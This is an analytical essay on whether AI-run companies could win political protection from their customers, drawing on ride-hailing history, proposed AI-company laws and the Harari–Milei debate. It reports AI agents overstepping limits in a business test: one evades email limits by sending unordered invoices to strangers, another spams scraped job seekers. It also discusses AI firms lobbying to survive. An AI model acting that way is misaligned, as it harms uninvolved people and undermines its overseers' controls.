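# Whether AI-Run Organizations Could Build Human Constituencies That Defend Them Politically

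## How can customers protect a company from being banned?

Some companies start selling a service before the law clearly allows it, then ask their customers for political help when officials try to stop them. Uber did this in New York City in 2015, when Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed a cap on its growth. The company added a "de Blasio" button to its app. Riders who pressed it saw a twenty-five-minute wait for a car, Uber's depiction of service under the cap, and then a petition against the mayor's plan. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. The mayor dropped the plan, at least for a while.

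The riders who signed were a constituency for Uber, meaning people outside an organization's leadership who will act politically, or whom officials expect to act, when someone threatens it. Employees are a company's more familiar constituency, but an AI-run organization, one in which AI systems make the main operating decisions, might have millions of customers and hardly any employees. Whether those customers could protect it from a ban depends on how customers protect any company, and most of what scholars know about that comes from ride-hailing, home rental and the big internet platforms.

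### Businesses that plan to change the law

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, by the law professors Barry and Pollman (2016), uses the New York fight as a leading example of regulatory entrepreneurship, which means pursuing a business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Ordinary corporate lobbying is mostly defensive. American carmakers, for example, have lobbied for decades against fuel-efficiency rules, but they were not founded on a plan to change the law. Tesla's founders, by contrast, decided early that they had to sell directly to buyers, which many states prohibited. The term applies to a line of business rather than a whole firm. Google's search engine was plainly legal when the company began working on self-driving cars, which could pay off only if states allowed them on their roads.

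Barry and Pollman describe three tactics that such companies add to the usual lobbying. One is to operate in a legal gray area, real or manufactured. A taxi statute, read literally, may forbid the new service, but the company argues that the law's drafters cannot have had a phone app in mind. In San Francisco, its first city, Uber reportedly ignored a cease-and-desist demand from transit regulators. In Paris it paid its drivers' fines and kept advertising. Whether a company will take this risk depends largely on the penalty. It can treat a modest fine as a cost of doing business, but some states punish unlicensed money transfer with prison, and mobile-payment companies have been more careful about those laws.

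Another tactic is to grow "too big to ban" before regulators respond. Uber at times cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride. The fantasy-sports sites FanDuel and DraftKings each spent more than $100 million on television advertising, and when New York's attorney general declared them illegal in 2015, both pointed to their hundreds of thousands of players in the state. A study of Uber in Poland found that platforms, with help from some state officials, actively slowed down other officials and used the time they gained to attach more consumers to the service (Mazur and Serafin, 2022).

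Entering a market early also helps a company because new laws are hard to pass. Research that Barry and Pollman cite finds a strong bias toward the status quo in American policy. A company that waits for permission needs a majority for a new law, but if it is already carrying passengers under an unclear old law, its opponents are often the ones who need that majority.

The remaining tactic is user mobilization, a company's effort to get its users to press officials on its behalf. Uber's button was one form of it. Airbnb, which lets hosts rent out their homes to travelers, used an older form in 2015 against a San Francisco ballot measure that would have tightened the limits on short-term rentals. It spent $8.4 million, and more than 2,000 volunteers knocked on some 285,000 doors. In its advertisements, hosts explained how the rent paid for a daughter's childcare or helped support an elderly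 parent. Voters rejected the measure by ten points.

Not every company has customers it could use in this way. Barry and Pollman look for a business that can add users quickly and cheaply, is often in contact with them through a channel suited to sending messages, and appeals to a broad public. Knowing where users live helps, because legislators pay more attention to their own voters. It also helps if some users are well off, since policy tends to follow the preferences of high earners, and if others have a sympathetic story to tell. It helps most if the service involves something users really need or feel is part of who they are.

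Barry and Pollman rely heavily on press accounts of prominent fights, in which nearly every company was also paying lobbyists. Their cases are good evidence of how the tactics work, but they cannot establish how much the users contributed. Measuring that for ride-hailing requires a statistical comparison across many places.

### Why customers seldom organize, and what an app changes

Without the button, few of those riders would have written to the mayor. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When everyone in a large group gets a benefit whether or not they helped win it, each member does best to leave the work to others.

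Suppose, using invented figures, that a ban would cost each of 100,000 riders $200 a year in more expensive and slower trips, or $20 million a year in total. A rider who spends an hour finding the right official and writing a letter might raise the chance of defeating the ban by one in 100,000. That is worth a fifth of a cent to her, so she has little reason to spend the hour. A taxi owner who stands to lose $50,000 if the ban fails has 250 times as much at stake, and there are few enough owners that they can share the cost of a lobbyist and notice who has not paid. A rule can therefore survive even when it costs the public more than its beneficiaries gain, because the gains are concentrated while the costs are spread thinly.

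Put a little more formally, a rider acts if

*p* × *B* + *S* > *C*

where *p* is the difference her action makes to the chance of stopping the ban, *B* is what the ban would cost her, *S* is the satisfaction of having her say, and *C* is the time and trouble of acting. The app does almost nothing to *p* or *B*, whose product stays near zero. What it does is cut *C* from an hour to a few seconds, and then a very small *S*, a moment's irritation with the mayor, is enough. The company pays for the organizing because, unlike any of its riders, it has a concentrated stake of its own. Uber also offered what Olson called selective incentives, private rewards that go only to those who take part: free rides to a protest at City Hall, and free t-shirts and sandwiches for passersby who joined it. TikTok used the same cheap channel in March 2024, when, as Fortune (2024) reported, a notification let users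 call their representatives from inside the app.

Making protest easy also has drawbacks for the company. An official who knows that a protest took three seconds learns little about how strongly the sender feels. And the company usually writes the text. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen 2020) observes that Uber's app helped consumers overcome their collective action problem while letting Uber control what they told policymakers. The paper also describes a case in India where this approach failed. In 2015 Facebook wanted to offer Indians a free, stripped-down internet service called Free Basics, and it spent $45 million on publicity, partly to bring supportive comments to the telecommunications regulator. The regulator complained that the comments followed a template and did not answer its questions, and it objected to Facebook appointing itself the spokesman of its users.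 It ruled against the service in February 2016.

### Influence without a campaign

Culpepper and Thelen focus mainly on what they call platform power, the deference officials show a company because many consumers rely on it, even when the company asks for nothing. This differs from user mobilization, in which the company asks its users to act and they do. A legislator might drop a proposal because they expect it to anger people who would lose the service, even if no user has contacted them.

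Political scientists had long distinguished two other sources of business influence. Instrumental power covers a company's efforts to persuade officials, such as hiring lobbyists and giving to campaigns. Structural power comes from the economy's need for private investment. A government that burdens a manufacturer risks closed plants and lost jobs, so the manufacturer may get its way without lobbying. Platform power resembles structural power in that it arises from a company's normal business and works through what politicians fear. But Culpepper and Thelen point out that Google and Facebook employ relatively few people, and that nobody expects either to stop investing in its platform because of a new regulation. Politicians fear instead that voters will punish them for disrupting services that have become part of daily life. An organization with almost no workers could in principle inspire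 that fear as easily as one with thousands.

Culpepper and Thelen argue that platform companies such as Amazon and Google draw power from consumers who both rely on them and like them, and who therefore side with the company against the regulator. Dependence alone is not enough, since people want the state to watch the electricity company's prices precisely because everyone depends on it. Nor is affection alone, since people are fond of Lego but could manage without it. Their evidence of goodwill towards platforms dates from 2018. Platform companies took five of the top six places in a global brand ranking by the polling firm YouGov. In a survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 74% of respondents trusted the technology sector to do what is right, and no other industry scored above 62%. The Pew Research Center found that 56% of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information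 online, while 39% wanted the government to do it.

These figures measure liking and trust. They don't measure how many people would change their vote to keep a service, which is what a nervous legislator cares about, and Culpepper and Thelen call their own contribution primarily conceptual. More fundamentally, their argument is hard to test, because if a legislature never takes up a ban, an outsider cannot easily tell whether its members feared consumers or agreed with them. Culpepper and Thelen accept that platforms have often got what they wanted because the public wanted it too.

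Kang's *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* partly defends the companies on this point. Kang argues that taxi and hotel rules had protected established firms for years with little public scrutiny, and that Uber and Airbnb, by operating without permission, forced governments to reconsider those rules with the public watching. On this view, an official who spares a popular service is doing an elected official's job. The defense seems strongest where the rule mainly protected established firms. It is weaker where a service harms people who do not use it, or where users know only what the company has told them about the rule, as when riders who pressed the "de Blasio" button got the same twenty-five-minute forecast every time.

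### Where the protection fails

Culpepper and Thelen argue that companies lose consumer support when an issue sets users' interests against the company's. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data from the servers of the big platforms. The European Parliament was already drafting a privacy law, with plenty of corporate lobbying and little public attention. After the revelations, the platforms looked to many Europeans like partners in surveillance, and the law came out considerably stronger. In 2018, after news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had exploited Facebook users' data, a sweeping privacy law in California went from draft to statute in a week. Neither law took a service away from anybody, which surely made it easier for users to support them.

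Support can also weaken when people start thinking as citizens rather than consumers. In Denmark, the argument about Uber was mainly about tax. Taxi companies suggested that Uber's prices were low because its drivers did not pay tax. The country's largest union hired a comic actor to star in films as "Poul Uberman", an Uber enthusiast whose colleagues and mother-in-law kept telling him he was harming the welfare state. The films drew 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Danes who might have liked cheaper rides heard that these took money from their hospitals and nursing homes, and Uber lost the argument.

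How well customers can protect a company also depends on where they vote. Uber's riders mostly live and vote where they ride. Airbnb's guests come from elsewhere, so a mayor risks little by annoying them, while the neighbors who complain about them are the mayor's own voters. Airbnb won its San Francisco ballot fight with local hosts at the front of the campaign, but Culpepper and Thelen count San Francisco, along with New York, New Orleans, Seattle and Berlin, among the cities where a local backlash followed. In Europe, the company responded by taking its case to the European Commission, whose territory includes many tourists who want cheap rooms.

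Popularity protects a company least in court, because federal judges have life tenure and don't face election. The file-sharing service Napster gained users from the publicity around the record industry's lawsuit, but it still lost the case and went bankrupt. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet, lost in the Supreme Court and also went bankrupt. Kang adds that popularity is little help against private plaintiffs. If the law lets a competitor or an injured customer sue, they can do so even when elected officials are reluctant to act. Culpepper and Thelen expect any lasting check on platform power to come from courts and competition authorities, because consumers have less influence over them.

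### A legislator's arithmetic

How much anger would it take to frighten an elected official? Suppose a legislator won her last election by 8,000 votes, 204,000 to 196,000, and is thinking of banning a service that 120,000 voters in her district use. Suppose also that only anger over the ban would change anyone's vote.

If 2% of the users switch from her to her opponent, she loses 2,400 votes and he gains 2,400. Her margin falls by 4,800, to 3,200, and she keeps her seat. If 5% switch, or 6,000 users, her margin falls by 12,000 and she loses by 4,000. The candidates tie if 4,000 users switch, or one in thirty. A user who is angry enough to stay home but not to vote for her opponent reduces her margin by one vote instead of two, so it would take 8,000 of them to produce a tie.

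The number of votes at risk depends on both how many users a service has and what share of them would switch. If a service had only 12,000 users in the district but half of them would switch, she could lose 6,000 votes, the same number as with the service that has 120,000. A small group of people who have arranged their working lives around an app may be more dangerous to her than a large group who find it handy.

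The legislator also doesn't know what percentage of users would switch their votes. The share that would unseat her is somewhere between 2% and 5%, and a poll is unlikely to be that precise. If she is cautious, she may back away from a ban because 5% seems possible, which would protect the company even if no voter had switched. A petition signed by 30,000 people in the district would give her only a little evidence, since it would show that a quarter of the users there are willing to tap a button. She would probably learn more from 500 people attending a weekday hearing.

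Suppose the district also has 10,000 voters who want the ban, such as taxi drivers, their families, and residents worried about safety. Of these, 2,500 voted for her opponent last time but would switch to her if she passed it. That would add 5,000 votes to her margin, so she would win by 1,000 even if 5% of the users switched away. Another 1,500 voted for her last time but would desert her if she dropped the ban, which would cut her margin to 5,000. She can now pass the ban and still win, but dropping it is safer unless the ban has a few thousand more determined supporters.

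A colleague who won by 40,000 votes could ignore most of this pressure. With the same number of users in his district, 20,000 of them, or one in six, would have to switch sides to erase his margin. So even if legislators from marginal districts won't vote to ban a service, it can still be banned when most seats in the chamber are safe. Voters also weigh many things besides one app, and the ban may be years old by election day. Culpepper and Thelen remark that consumers angry at platforms have short memories, and there is no obvious reason why anger on a platform's behalf should last longer.

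In 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, failed to persuade the Washington, D.C., council to allow driverless taxis. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described heavy spending on lobbyists after council members put off approval until the city finished a long-overdue study. Waymo also encouraged its supporters to write to city hall, and Masley, in *What's blocking Waymo in DC and how can we fix it?*, reports that it got 1,500 residents to make contact. Labor unions opposed Waymo, according to Axios' *Waymo expects D.C. robotaxi talks to continue this summer* (2026). Collins (2026), in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*, reports that activists and council members debated job losses and public safety. A council committee killed the bill on November 12, according to Bash's *Legislation to bring autonomous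 vehicles to DC fails* (2026).

Waymo was in a much weaker position than Uber had been in New York, where riders were defending a service they already had. Waymo's supporters were asking for one they had never been able to use at home. The company was still testing its cars with a human inside, and even under the bill nobody in the District could have boarded a robotaxi before 2028. We can't determine from a single committee vote whether this disadvantage or the unions mattered more.

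### Degrees of "unbannable"

A service is "unbannable" here when officials could lawfully ban it but will not pass or enforce a ban because of the political consequences. The term does not imply that a ban would be technically difficult. Officials could have Uber's cars off the road in a week if they were prepared to accept the consequences. Whether a service is unbannable also depends on the particular officials and the time, as the legislator with the safe seat illustrates.

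Customers can protect a company to varying degrees. In the strongest case, no ban passes. This includes proposals that are publicly defeated, like New York's proposed cap on Uber in 2015, and those that legislators abandon before anyone outside the legislature hears of them.

In other cases a ban exists but nobody enforces it. When Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Uber to cease operating in the state, Uber sent its Virginia users the contact details of the little-known official responsible, who received hundreds of angry emails within days. The company also hired a team of lobbyists. Within 48 hours, the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. Barry and Pollman write that, for the company, a credible promise not to enforce a law is as good as an amendment. But a new secretary can withdraw that promise, and competitors can still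 sue where the law allows private suits.

Finally, officials may replace a ban with conditions. Virginia did this several weeks later, when it granted Uber and its competitor Lyft temporary permits to operate. Uber's lobbyists had submitted the proposed permit, so the company had a large influence on the terms of its own regulation. Conditions can also constrain a company's business. The failed D.C. bill would have limited each robotaxi operator to 200 vehicles, and Waymo objected that a cap would keep it from serving the city properly. *The politics of Uber* (Valdez, 2022) describes the platforms' success as uneven because they have had to adapt to different regulatory settings.

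Customers are least reliable as defenders when regulators propose conditions rather than a ban. Culpepper and Thelen concede that, at least in theory, consumers have no reason to oppose a rule that benefits them and keeps the service convenient, and that they might well welcome rules on competition or on the use of their data. A rider who would be furious to lose a ride-hailing app may not care whether its drivers carry more insurance. Regulators can therefore do a good deal short of a ban. Many of Airbnb's most lucrative cities required hosts to register, limited the length of stays and arranged to collect tax, and these rules held back the company's growth there without closing it down.

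## What AI-run organizations exist, and what may they do in politics?

Several AI-run organizations exist, but they have so far been too small to call on their users for political support. Uber, Airbnb and Facebook have done this, but human executives decided when. Officials in Argentina and Delaware have drafted laws for companies that AI would manage.

Businesses differ in how much they leave to AI. In some, human managers make the decisions and use AI for advice. In others, an AI system runs the business day to day and a human owner approves major decisions. An owner may also provide the money and leave every decision to the AI, much as most shareholders leave the running of a company to its chief executive. An organization could conceivably have no human owner, though this is still mostly a subject for legal theorists.

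Job titles are a poor guide to where a business belongs on this scale. The spirits company Dictador appointed a humanoid robot called Mika as its experimental chief executive, but it was still a company run by people with an AI tool. Human executives kept the major decisions, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*.

### Small businesses under AI management

Steve-001, which the San Francisco startup Skyfall AI launched on November 9, 2026, comes closer to being an AI-run organization. It is a network of AI agents that runs three small digital businesses Skyfall has bought, and a human owner approves the most important decisions. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one business increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another was still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge. Skyfall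 says the second business had been losing revenue for five years and is now gaining customers again, so keeping its revenue near that level may count as a success.

These trials were short. Steve had managed two of the businesses for a little over two months and the third for a week. The percentages also don't show how big the businesses are, since a business that goes from $1,000 a month to $2,277 has grown by 127.7%.

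The owner controls Steve through a set of rules. Before Steve acts, a separate program checks the decision against those rules and allows it, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for her approval, or blocks it. An owner might let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 and decide on larger ones herself. Within such limits, Steve can rewrite its own code and instructions. During a website update, two of its agents kept passing the same task back and forth, so Steve changed its own rules to have a coordinating agent settle such disputes. How much the owner decides therefore depends on the limits she sets. If she raises them far enough, she becomes a passive owner without having to change the software or the company's legal form.

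Many people still work in the background. The Logic reports that Skyfall has 25 staff, though most are presumably there to build Steve rather than to look after three small businesses.

Another company, Andon Labs, has handed over more of the decisions. It opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, run by an AI agent called Luna. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes an ordinary-looking boutique where human attendants greet customers and restock shelves, while Luna handles hiring, inventory, prices and suppliers. According to Fortune (2026), Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs says the arrangement has no human "decision-makers". Andon Labs has not withdrawn completely, however. It is the legal employer of the two full-time workers Luna hired and guarantees their pay, and Luna told Sherwood News that it had a board of advisers at the company.

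Andon Labs also has an AI-run café in Stockholm. Willison (2026) relays some of its early mistakes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. The AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers.

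In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs reports a test with much less human help. It gave each of seven models a computer, an email address, a payment account and $300 in the bank, and told it to make as much money as it could. In 72 hours, the seven sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors and no users. They had no revenue apart from $5 that the model Grok 4.5 paid itself. Their combined bank balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20, and running the models cost about another $2,800.

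Some of the agents also behaved badly. Qwen 3.8 offered to audit people's software. When it reached the limits on its outgoing email, it got around them by having the payment company deliver 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, to strangers who had not ordered any work. Grok 4.5 took job seekers' addresses from a public hiring thread and sent them so many offers of a résumé service that one of them started a new thread to complain. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and voided the invoices. Other agents did very little, including one that was idle for more than 40 hours.

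Most people would also fail to build a business in three days with $300, so the agents' lack of revenue is weak evidence about what AI can manage. How the agents treated strangers matters more here, because a company that annoys everyone it contacts can't expect the public to defend it. Their one visible supporter was a developer who recommended Qwen's auditing service on social media in exchange for a free audit.

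None of these organizations is close to having a mass customer base, and even the larger plans are modest. On the website of Y Combinator, a startup investor, the founder of a company called Rocketable was looking for software products with annual profits of $250,000 to $600,000, which AI agents would run in place of employees. Such a product would have about 4,200 customers if it took in $1 million a year and each customer paid $20 a month. If they all lived in the United States, they would average about ten per congressional district, too few to worry even a legislator with a narrow margin.

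An AI-run organization could get customers faster by buying a business that already has them, as Skyfall did. Skyfall plans to spend $2 million on five more startups, which is less than a quarter of what Airbnb spent on one ballot measure in San Francisco. An AI-run organization could more plausibly reach millions of customers if an established platform handed over its management to AI one decision at a time. The platform's customers might not notice, and the platform would keep whatever political protection they already gave it.

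### Legal forms for a company without managers

An AI-run business can already operate inside an ordinary company that people own. Delaware corporations must have human directors (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026, *How to Count AIs*), but those directors can leave most decisions to software. Several governments and scholars now want to create a legal form for companies with AI managers.

Argentina's proposal is the most ambitious. The government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's companies law on May 29, 2026, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval. President Javier Milei has promoted it as a home for the "non-human corporation". The draft, *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), defines an "automated company" as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs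 no employees for its ordinary operation. The company must declare its automation in its bylaws and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for damage its AI systems cause. Its members risk only what they agreed to contribute, although a court can hold them responsible if they used the company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights.

The bill also creates a decentralized autonomous company, whose governing rules run as code on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) explains that even this form, the more autonomous of the two, must have a human representative to sign for it and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. It must also have a human compliance officer where money-laundering rules apply. Human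 shareholders would be optional, because the draft requires only one member, which can be another company. Tracing the human owners through a chain of companies could therefore take some work, although the draft prohibits hidden partners.

Two less noticed provisions of the draft could matter in a political fight. A company that states no purpose in its bylaws may carry on any lawful activity, and the bylaws may direct its profits to any use. The draft also bars company registries and enforcement authorities from issuing resolutions that restrict or add conditions to what it allows. An official who wanted to tighten company law for automated companies would therefore probably have to ask Congress for a new law, and customers have the most influence over elected legislators.

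The bill has moved slowly. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind it, presented it to a Senate committee in June, according to Convergencialatina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote*. *Senado* (Ybarra, 2026) reports that the governing party revived the stalled debate on August 11. La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) describes specialists still giving the committee conflicting advice later that month.

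Delaware, the legal home of more than a million businesses, is considering a more cautious experiment. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, which an AI agent would manage day to day. At the agent's direction, the AIC could own property, take on obligations and sue in its own name. Its single member would have to keep it adequately funded and, in return, would not be liable for its debts unless the member used it for fraud or a willful violation of the law. The AIC would also have to keep a log of its activities, which would help investigators because there would be few human insiders to question. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the proposal's two backers are not neutral. Patibanda-Sanchez is the secretary of state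 who would run the program, and Nay founded the company helping to design it.

AICs would exist only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial that exempts participants from certain laws. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), leaves admission to a committee whose ten voting members include the attorney general and the chief justice. The agency that administers a law can refuse to exempt an applicant from it. The applicant must swear that it can terminate its AI agent and must explain in advance how it would wind down its dealings with customers. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez add that an AIC would have to tell customers that they are taking part in a test and when the test will end.

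The program would expire after 30 months, which would remove the advantage that Uber gained by entering markets early. The AICs' supporters would then need a majority to pass a new law, while their opponents could just wait for the trial to end. The draft, dated June 2, 2026, had no bill number and would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house. In mid-July its backers were still presenting it as a proposal.

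AI agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear, so after one of them causes harm a court may be unable to establish which agent did it or for whom. To address this, Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which identifiable humans would own and AIs would run. A legal act would count as the A-corp's only if it had a secure digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited permissions to other AIs. An investigator could then trace any contract or payment, including a payment to a political group, to the human owners.

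Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to develop stable goals and to obey the law. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost anything, so the AIs in charge of an A-corp would avoid lawsuits that might deprive it of either. They would also share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Nobody has tested this, because the A-corp exists only as a scholarly proposal. If the theory is right, an A-corp would also have reason to fight a hostile law, because doing so can protect its assets just as obeying a settled law can.

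Some American states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho and Utah have passed laws declaring that AI is not a legal person, according to the website Mentat. A Missouri House bill, *HB 1746*, would also void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager and prevent AI systems from owning property. Owners would be responsible for harm their AI causes and would have to supervise any system that could affect people's welfare.

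A law that only denies personhood to AI would do little to stop AI-run organizations, because the company is the legal person and the AI is legally one of its tools. Skyfall could run Steve-001 under such a law without changing anything. Missouri's bill would be a bigger obstacle, but a company could appoint a human director who accepted whatever the AI recommended. Whether that worked would depend on how strictly courts read the duty to supervise.

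### What such a company could do in politics

American companies can publish their opinions, hire lobbyists and challenge regulations in court. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United* (2010), they have also been able to spend as much as they like on advertising for or against a candidate, provided they do not coordinate with a campaign. Federal law still bars them from giving money directly to candidates for Congress or the presidency, though many states let companies give to state candidates. Foreign companies, which would include an automated company in Buenos Aires, may not spend money on American elections.

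These rights belong to the company, so an AI-run company could use them even if the AI has no rights of its own. If an AI agent writes an advertisement and the company pays for it, the company is the speaker. The personhood laws in Idaho and Utah would not, by themselves, stop an AI-run company there from taking part in politics.

Courts might take a different view of a company with no people in it. The majority in *Citizens United* defended corporate speech partly by describing corporations as "associations of citizens", a description that does not fit an ownerless company. But in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the court emphasized the public's interest in hearing an argument, which does not obviously depend on who is making it. A company with even one passive human owner would probably avoid the question.

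An AI-run company would still need some human help. A company can appear in federal court only through a licensed lawyer. It may set up a political action committee, which can give to federal candidates, but it must raise the money mainly from its managers and shareholders, and an AI-run company might have one shareholder and no managers. It could easily hire lobbyists. If the AI contacted legislators itself, it is unclear whether anyone would have to register, because the federal lobbying law is written around individuals who do this for pay.

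Any company with enough money can buy this kind of instrumental power, even if it has no loyal customers. An AI-run organization that also had enough customers could combine this power with their political support, as Uber did in Virginia, even if it had no employees to speak up for it.

### Harari's warning and Milei's reply

Milei made the case for non-human corporations in the *Financial Times*, and the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari replied there on June 8, 2026, in a column titled "We should not grant legal personhood to AI agents" (Buenos Aires Times, *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari*, 2026). La Nación (2026) reports that Harari described personhood as an all-purpose key that would also open the financial and political systems. An AI-run company could own assets, take people to court and donate to political campaigns. Harari also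 worried that an AI chief executive would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which for a purely corporate being amounts to death (The Irish Times, *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought*, 2026).

In remarks that Goldbard quotes, Harari imagines AI persons donating to politicians who give them more rights in return. Each new right could help them earn more, and so donate more. In a passage that the Future of Life Institute quotes, he also imagines highly successful companies with no human behind them "lobbying politicians, suing you in court".

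Argentina's bill would give personhood to the company rather than the AI, but the danger remains, because the company could fund politicians who promised to loosen the rules on automated companies, with much the same effect. The distinction does limit the argument of Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who sided with Harari and wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. Even if he is right about agents, lawmakers must still decide what the companies that use them may do.

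Milei replied on June 18 in Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), arguing that if AI-run firms are riskier than others, there is more reason to give them a legal form, because the people they harm need assets to claim. The penalties that apply when human managers break the law would also apply to autonomous firms. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* reports his view that recognition would make these firms easier to regulate, since authorities could monitor, fine or dissolve them. Without recognition, such firms might appear anyway and be harder to reach.

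Milei also accused Harari of contradicting himself. Harari says that AI will be reckless because nobody can send it to prison, but he also says it will do anything to escape bankruptcy. Milei argued that an AI that fears bankruptcy that much should be more careful than a human executive. This is a fair point about a healthy company with a lot to lose. But a company that is about to fail has little left to lose, and breaking the law may be its best chance of survival. Fear of bankruptcy can also lead a company into politics. If a new law would close its business, the company can't survive by obeying it, so it has a strong reason to spend what it has on stopping the law from passing.

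Milei said almost nothing about campaign money and lobbying in his reply. He came closest when discussing the Dutch East India Company, to which he had earlier compared his plan. Harari had pointed out that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and went on to rule the region as a private empire. Milei answered that it could do so only because the Dutch state had given it sovereign powers. This is historically accurate, but it somewhat supports Harari's fear that companies will persuade politicians to give them powers they should not have.

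Milei's main assurance was that the law could always dissolve an autonomous company or seize its assets. For a company with few customers, that is probably true. But Virginia had legal authority over Uber too, and its officials chose not to use it.

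## What did mobilizing users achieve for ride-hailing companies?

Uber asked its riders for political help in Virginia and other states. *By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2025) compares states where Uber did this with states where it did not, from 2012 to 2019. States where Uber mobilized its users were more likely to legalize ride-hailing, but they also had stricter rules to protect passengers. Lobbying was also associated with legalization, but with looser rules.

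Wen and colleagues count 130 local bans on ride-hailing companies in 64 cities between 2009 and 2019. The companies usually responded by asking the state legislature for a law that would override local ones, instead of fighting each city. In 2016 Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states.

### How the study measured campaigns and rules

Each observation is one state in one year, such as Ohio in 2014. Fifty states over eight years make 400 state-years. The period starts with the launch of UberX, a service in which people drive passengers in their own cars, and ends in 2019, when ride-hailing was legal in 49 states.

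Wen and colleagues counted a state-year as having a campaign if a ride-hailing company asked users to sign an online petition asking the state government to legalize ride-hailing. They found the petitions on company websites and in social media posts by people who had signed. They left out petitions to city governments, such as the one behind the "de Blasio" button. About 40 state-years had a campaign, all run by Uber.

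A state counted as having legalized ride-hailing once it had passed its first law allowing it. To measure strictness, Wen and colleagues counted how many of four rules the state had:

- more insurance than the companies had agreed on with insurers in March 2015
- fingerprint checks for drivers
- a commercial license for drivers
- a yearly vehicle inspection by a third party

Taxi companies wanted all four rules, and ride-hailing companies opposed them. The count is crude because it treats a vehicle inspection as equal to a fingerprint check, and it covers only the 220 state-years in which ride-hailing was already legal. The measure of lobbying is the percentage of a state's registered lobbyists who worked for ride-hailing companies, because 33 states do not require lobbyists to report their spending.

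The hardest problem is that Uber did not choose its states at random. It called on users when it was in trouble, which was likely in states preparing strict rules. In July 2014, for instance, it emailed customers around Chicago about a regulatory bill on the governor's desk. Capitol Fax's *Uber demands a veto* (2014) reprints the email, which warned customers that their right to choose was "one signature away from disappearing". Someone who saw only that the strict bill and the campaign occurred together might conclude that the campaign had led to the bill, when in fact the bill had led to the campaign.

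Wen and colleagues tried to solve this by using protests by Airbnb hosts as an instrumental variable, which is something that makes a campaign more likely but has no other connection to the outcome. Airbnb and Uber were growing in the same big cities at the same time and faced similar bans, so host protests help predict where Uber would mobilize riders. But Airbnb was promoting different bills before different committees, so the protests should not have affected ride-hailing law directly.

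Wen and colleagues first used host protests and other facts about each state to predict whether Uber would run a campaign there in a given year. The difference between the prediction and what Uber did reflects the company's other reasons for campaigning, perhaps including a threatening bill. They then added this difference to their main models as a control, to separate the campaign's effects from those of the other reasons. The models also control for taxi protests, local bans, party control of the state and several other factors.

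The instrument works only if host protests have no other link to ride-hailing rules, which is doubtful. A legislature that distrusts one app company may well distrust another, and that distrust would lead it both to provoke Airbnb's hosts and to regulate Uber strictly. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes in the two industries might be correlated, and they make no causal claims. They also say their results do not depend on using the instrument.

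### From coefficients to percentages

The models estimate effects on a logarithmic scale, so raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient turns it into a multiplier. The coefficient for mobilization and legalization is 1.555, which gives a multiplier of about 4.7. This is why the paper describes the chance of legalization as more than four times higher. The coefficient for mobilization and strictness is 0.563, which gives a multiplier of 1.76, or 76% more rules.

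The paper reports 20% fewer rules for an increase of one standard deviation in the companies' share of a state's lobbyists. A standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity varies, is 0.76 percentage points here, which in a state with 1,000 lobbyists would mean seven or eight more working for Uber or Lyft. The coefficient for strictness, −0.294, describes an increase of one full percentage point, which would mean 25% fewer rules, because *e* to the power of −0.294 is 0.75. For 0.76 points, the calculation is *e* to the power of −0.294 × 0.76, which is 0.80, or 20% fewer rules.

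| | Chance of legalization | Number of safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Uber mobilizes its users | 4.7 times as high | 76% more |
| Lobbying rises by one standard deviation | 45% higher | 20% fewer |

A 76% increase would mean less than one extra rule per state. In 2019, the 49 states with legal ride-hailing had 39 of these rules, an average of 0.8 each, and adding 76% would raise that average to 1.4. Nearly every state eventually legalized ride-hailing, so campaigns could have affected the timing of legalization much more than the outcome.

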